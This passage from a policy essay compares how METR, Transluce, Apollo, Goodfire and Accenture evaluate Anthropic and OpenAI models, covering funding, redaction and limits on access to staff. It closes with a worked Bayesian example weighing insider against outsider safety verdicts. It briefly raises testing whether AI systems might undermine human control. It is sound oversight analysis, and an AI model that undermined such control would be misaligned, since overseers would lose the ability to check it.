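METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no other payment for its first assessment under these arrangements, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out similar terms for a six-week project starting in December. The table compares both with the Gujarat trial.

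| | Gujarat trial | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the evaluators | A central fund | Not Anthropic | Not OpenAI |
| Who chooses them | Chance | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each person |
| What the company can cut | Nothing | Non-public information | Non-public information, and any results on internal-only models |
| Who issues the report | The auditor, to the regulator | METR, to the public | Transluce, to the public |

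Refusing payment removes the most obvious motive for leniency, but METR and Transluce still need a company's permission to do this work, and an evaluator who embarrasses the company may not be invited back. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but haven't settled the details. That gives Transluce some reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, though as a nonprofit that evaluates AI, it also has a reputation for independence to protect.

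Other arrangements are closer to the old system in Gujarat. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic said that the money should come from a pooled fund or from governments, but that neither option existed yet. At OpenAI, Goodfire will report mainly to the company's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked much like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined.

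### What evaluators can see and publish

Anthropic used its right to cut material from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was still free to state its main conclusions about risk, list what had been removed, and say which conclusions depended on it.

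A company could have real concerns about trade secrets whether the hidden evidence was good or bad for it. But when evidence is hidden, readers have to trust METR's judgment much as they previously had to trust Anthropic's. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this is a poor basis for safety standards, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. In Gujarat, by contrast, anyone who doubted an auditor could measure the chimney again. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a related view from Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, that repeatable tests matter as well as access.

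OpenAI's terms limit what the evaluators can learn from staff. Apollo Research may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved, and it must involve the company before any substantial conversation with other employees. According to Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, none of the evaluators can read the staff's internal messages (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

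Private conversations are one of the few ways to discover that employees are more worried than they say in public. A worried employee may keep quiet if the company chose her for the interview or has to know about it. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI can ask for confidential material to be removed from the report, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

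The company can also influence the evaluator's verdict by deciding what the evaluator examines. Apollo had planned to look at training, testing and OpenAI's internal use of its models. In early December its head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had reduced this to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called that a mischaracterisation (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). If Meinke is right, Apollo could report honestly on everything it saw and still be unable to say whether the models are safe.

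In 2026 Anthropic, an insider, and METR, an outsider, judged nearly the same evidence. That August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of Anthropic's report put the central estimate just under two and allowed for a higher true figure. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from that July's models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

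METR's conclusion was less reassuring than Anthropic's, as one would expect if working for Anthropic had affected its staff's judgment. But the difference was small and the number uncertain. METR said of its own later estimate, of about two, that it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. Anthropic had also shown METR the doubts it left out of the public version, so the two reports differ more in what the company chose to emphasise than in what its staff believed. Without the outside review, the public would not have known about those doubts.

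### Weighing an insider's verdict

Most of the time no reform is in place, and people have to decide how much to believe an insider. In an invented example, 20% of new products are dangerous, and a company's own scientist and an outside evaluator each test them. Both call 95% of the safe products safe, but the scientist also calls 50% of the dangerous ones safe, compared with 20% for the evaluator.

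If the insider says that a product is safe, the chance that it is dangerous is

(0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 11.6%

| | Insider | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of danger before the test | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of danger after "safe" | 11.6% | 5% |
| Chance of danger after "dangerous" | 71% | 80% |

The insider's reassurance lowers the chance that a product is dangerous by nearly half, while the outsider's lowers it by three-quarters. If a reform made the insider 80% less likely to pass a dangerous product, as the new system did for Gujarat's auditors, she would pass only 10% of dangerous products. A product she called safe would then have a 2.6% chance of being dangerous, a lower chance than if the outsider had called it safe.

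Even without any reform, the insider's warning is almost as informative as the outsider's. A warning should worry people more when it comes from someone who rarely raises false alarms, and in this example both people raise them for 5% of safe products. Wanting to find products safe should, if anything, make the insider raise fewer false alarms. If she raised them for only 1% of safe products, her warning would raise the chance of danger to 93%, compared with 80% for the outsider's.

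This holds even if expertise amplifies her bias. Suppose a more expert insider is so good at explaining danger away that she passes 70% of dangerous products. Her reassurance becomes less useful, leaving a 15.6% chance of danger. But if she warns of danger, and her false alarm rate is still 5%, the chance of danger rises from 20% to 60%.

The calculation assumes that people hear every verdict. If the company could secretly block half of the outsider's warnings, and the public took silence to mean that she had found nothing wrong, the chance of danger after silence would be 13.3%. The public would then learn less from the unbiased outsider's silence than from the biased insider's "safe". An evaluator who can at least announce that the company has blocked a report avoids this problem, because people can then tell a blocked report from a clean one.
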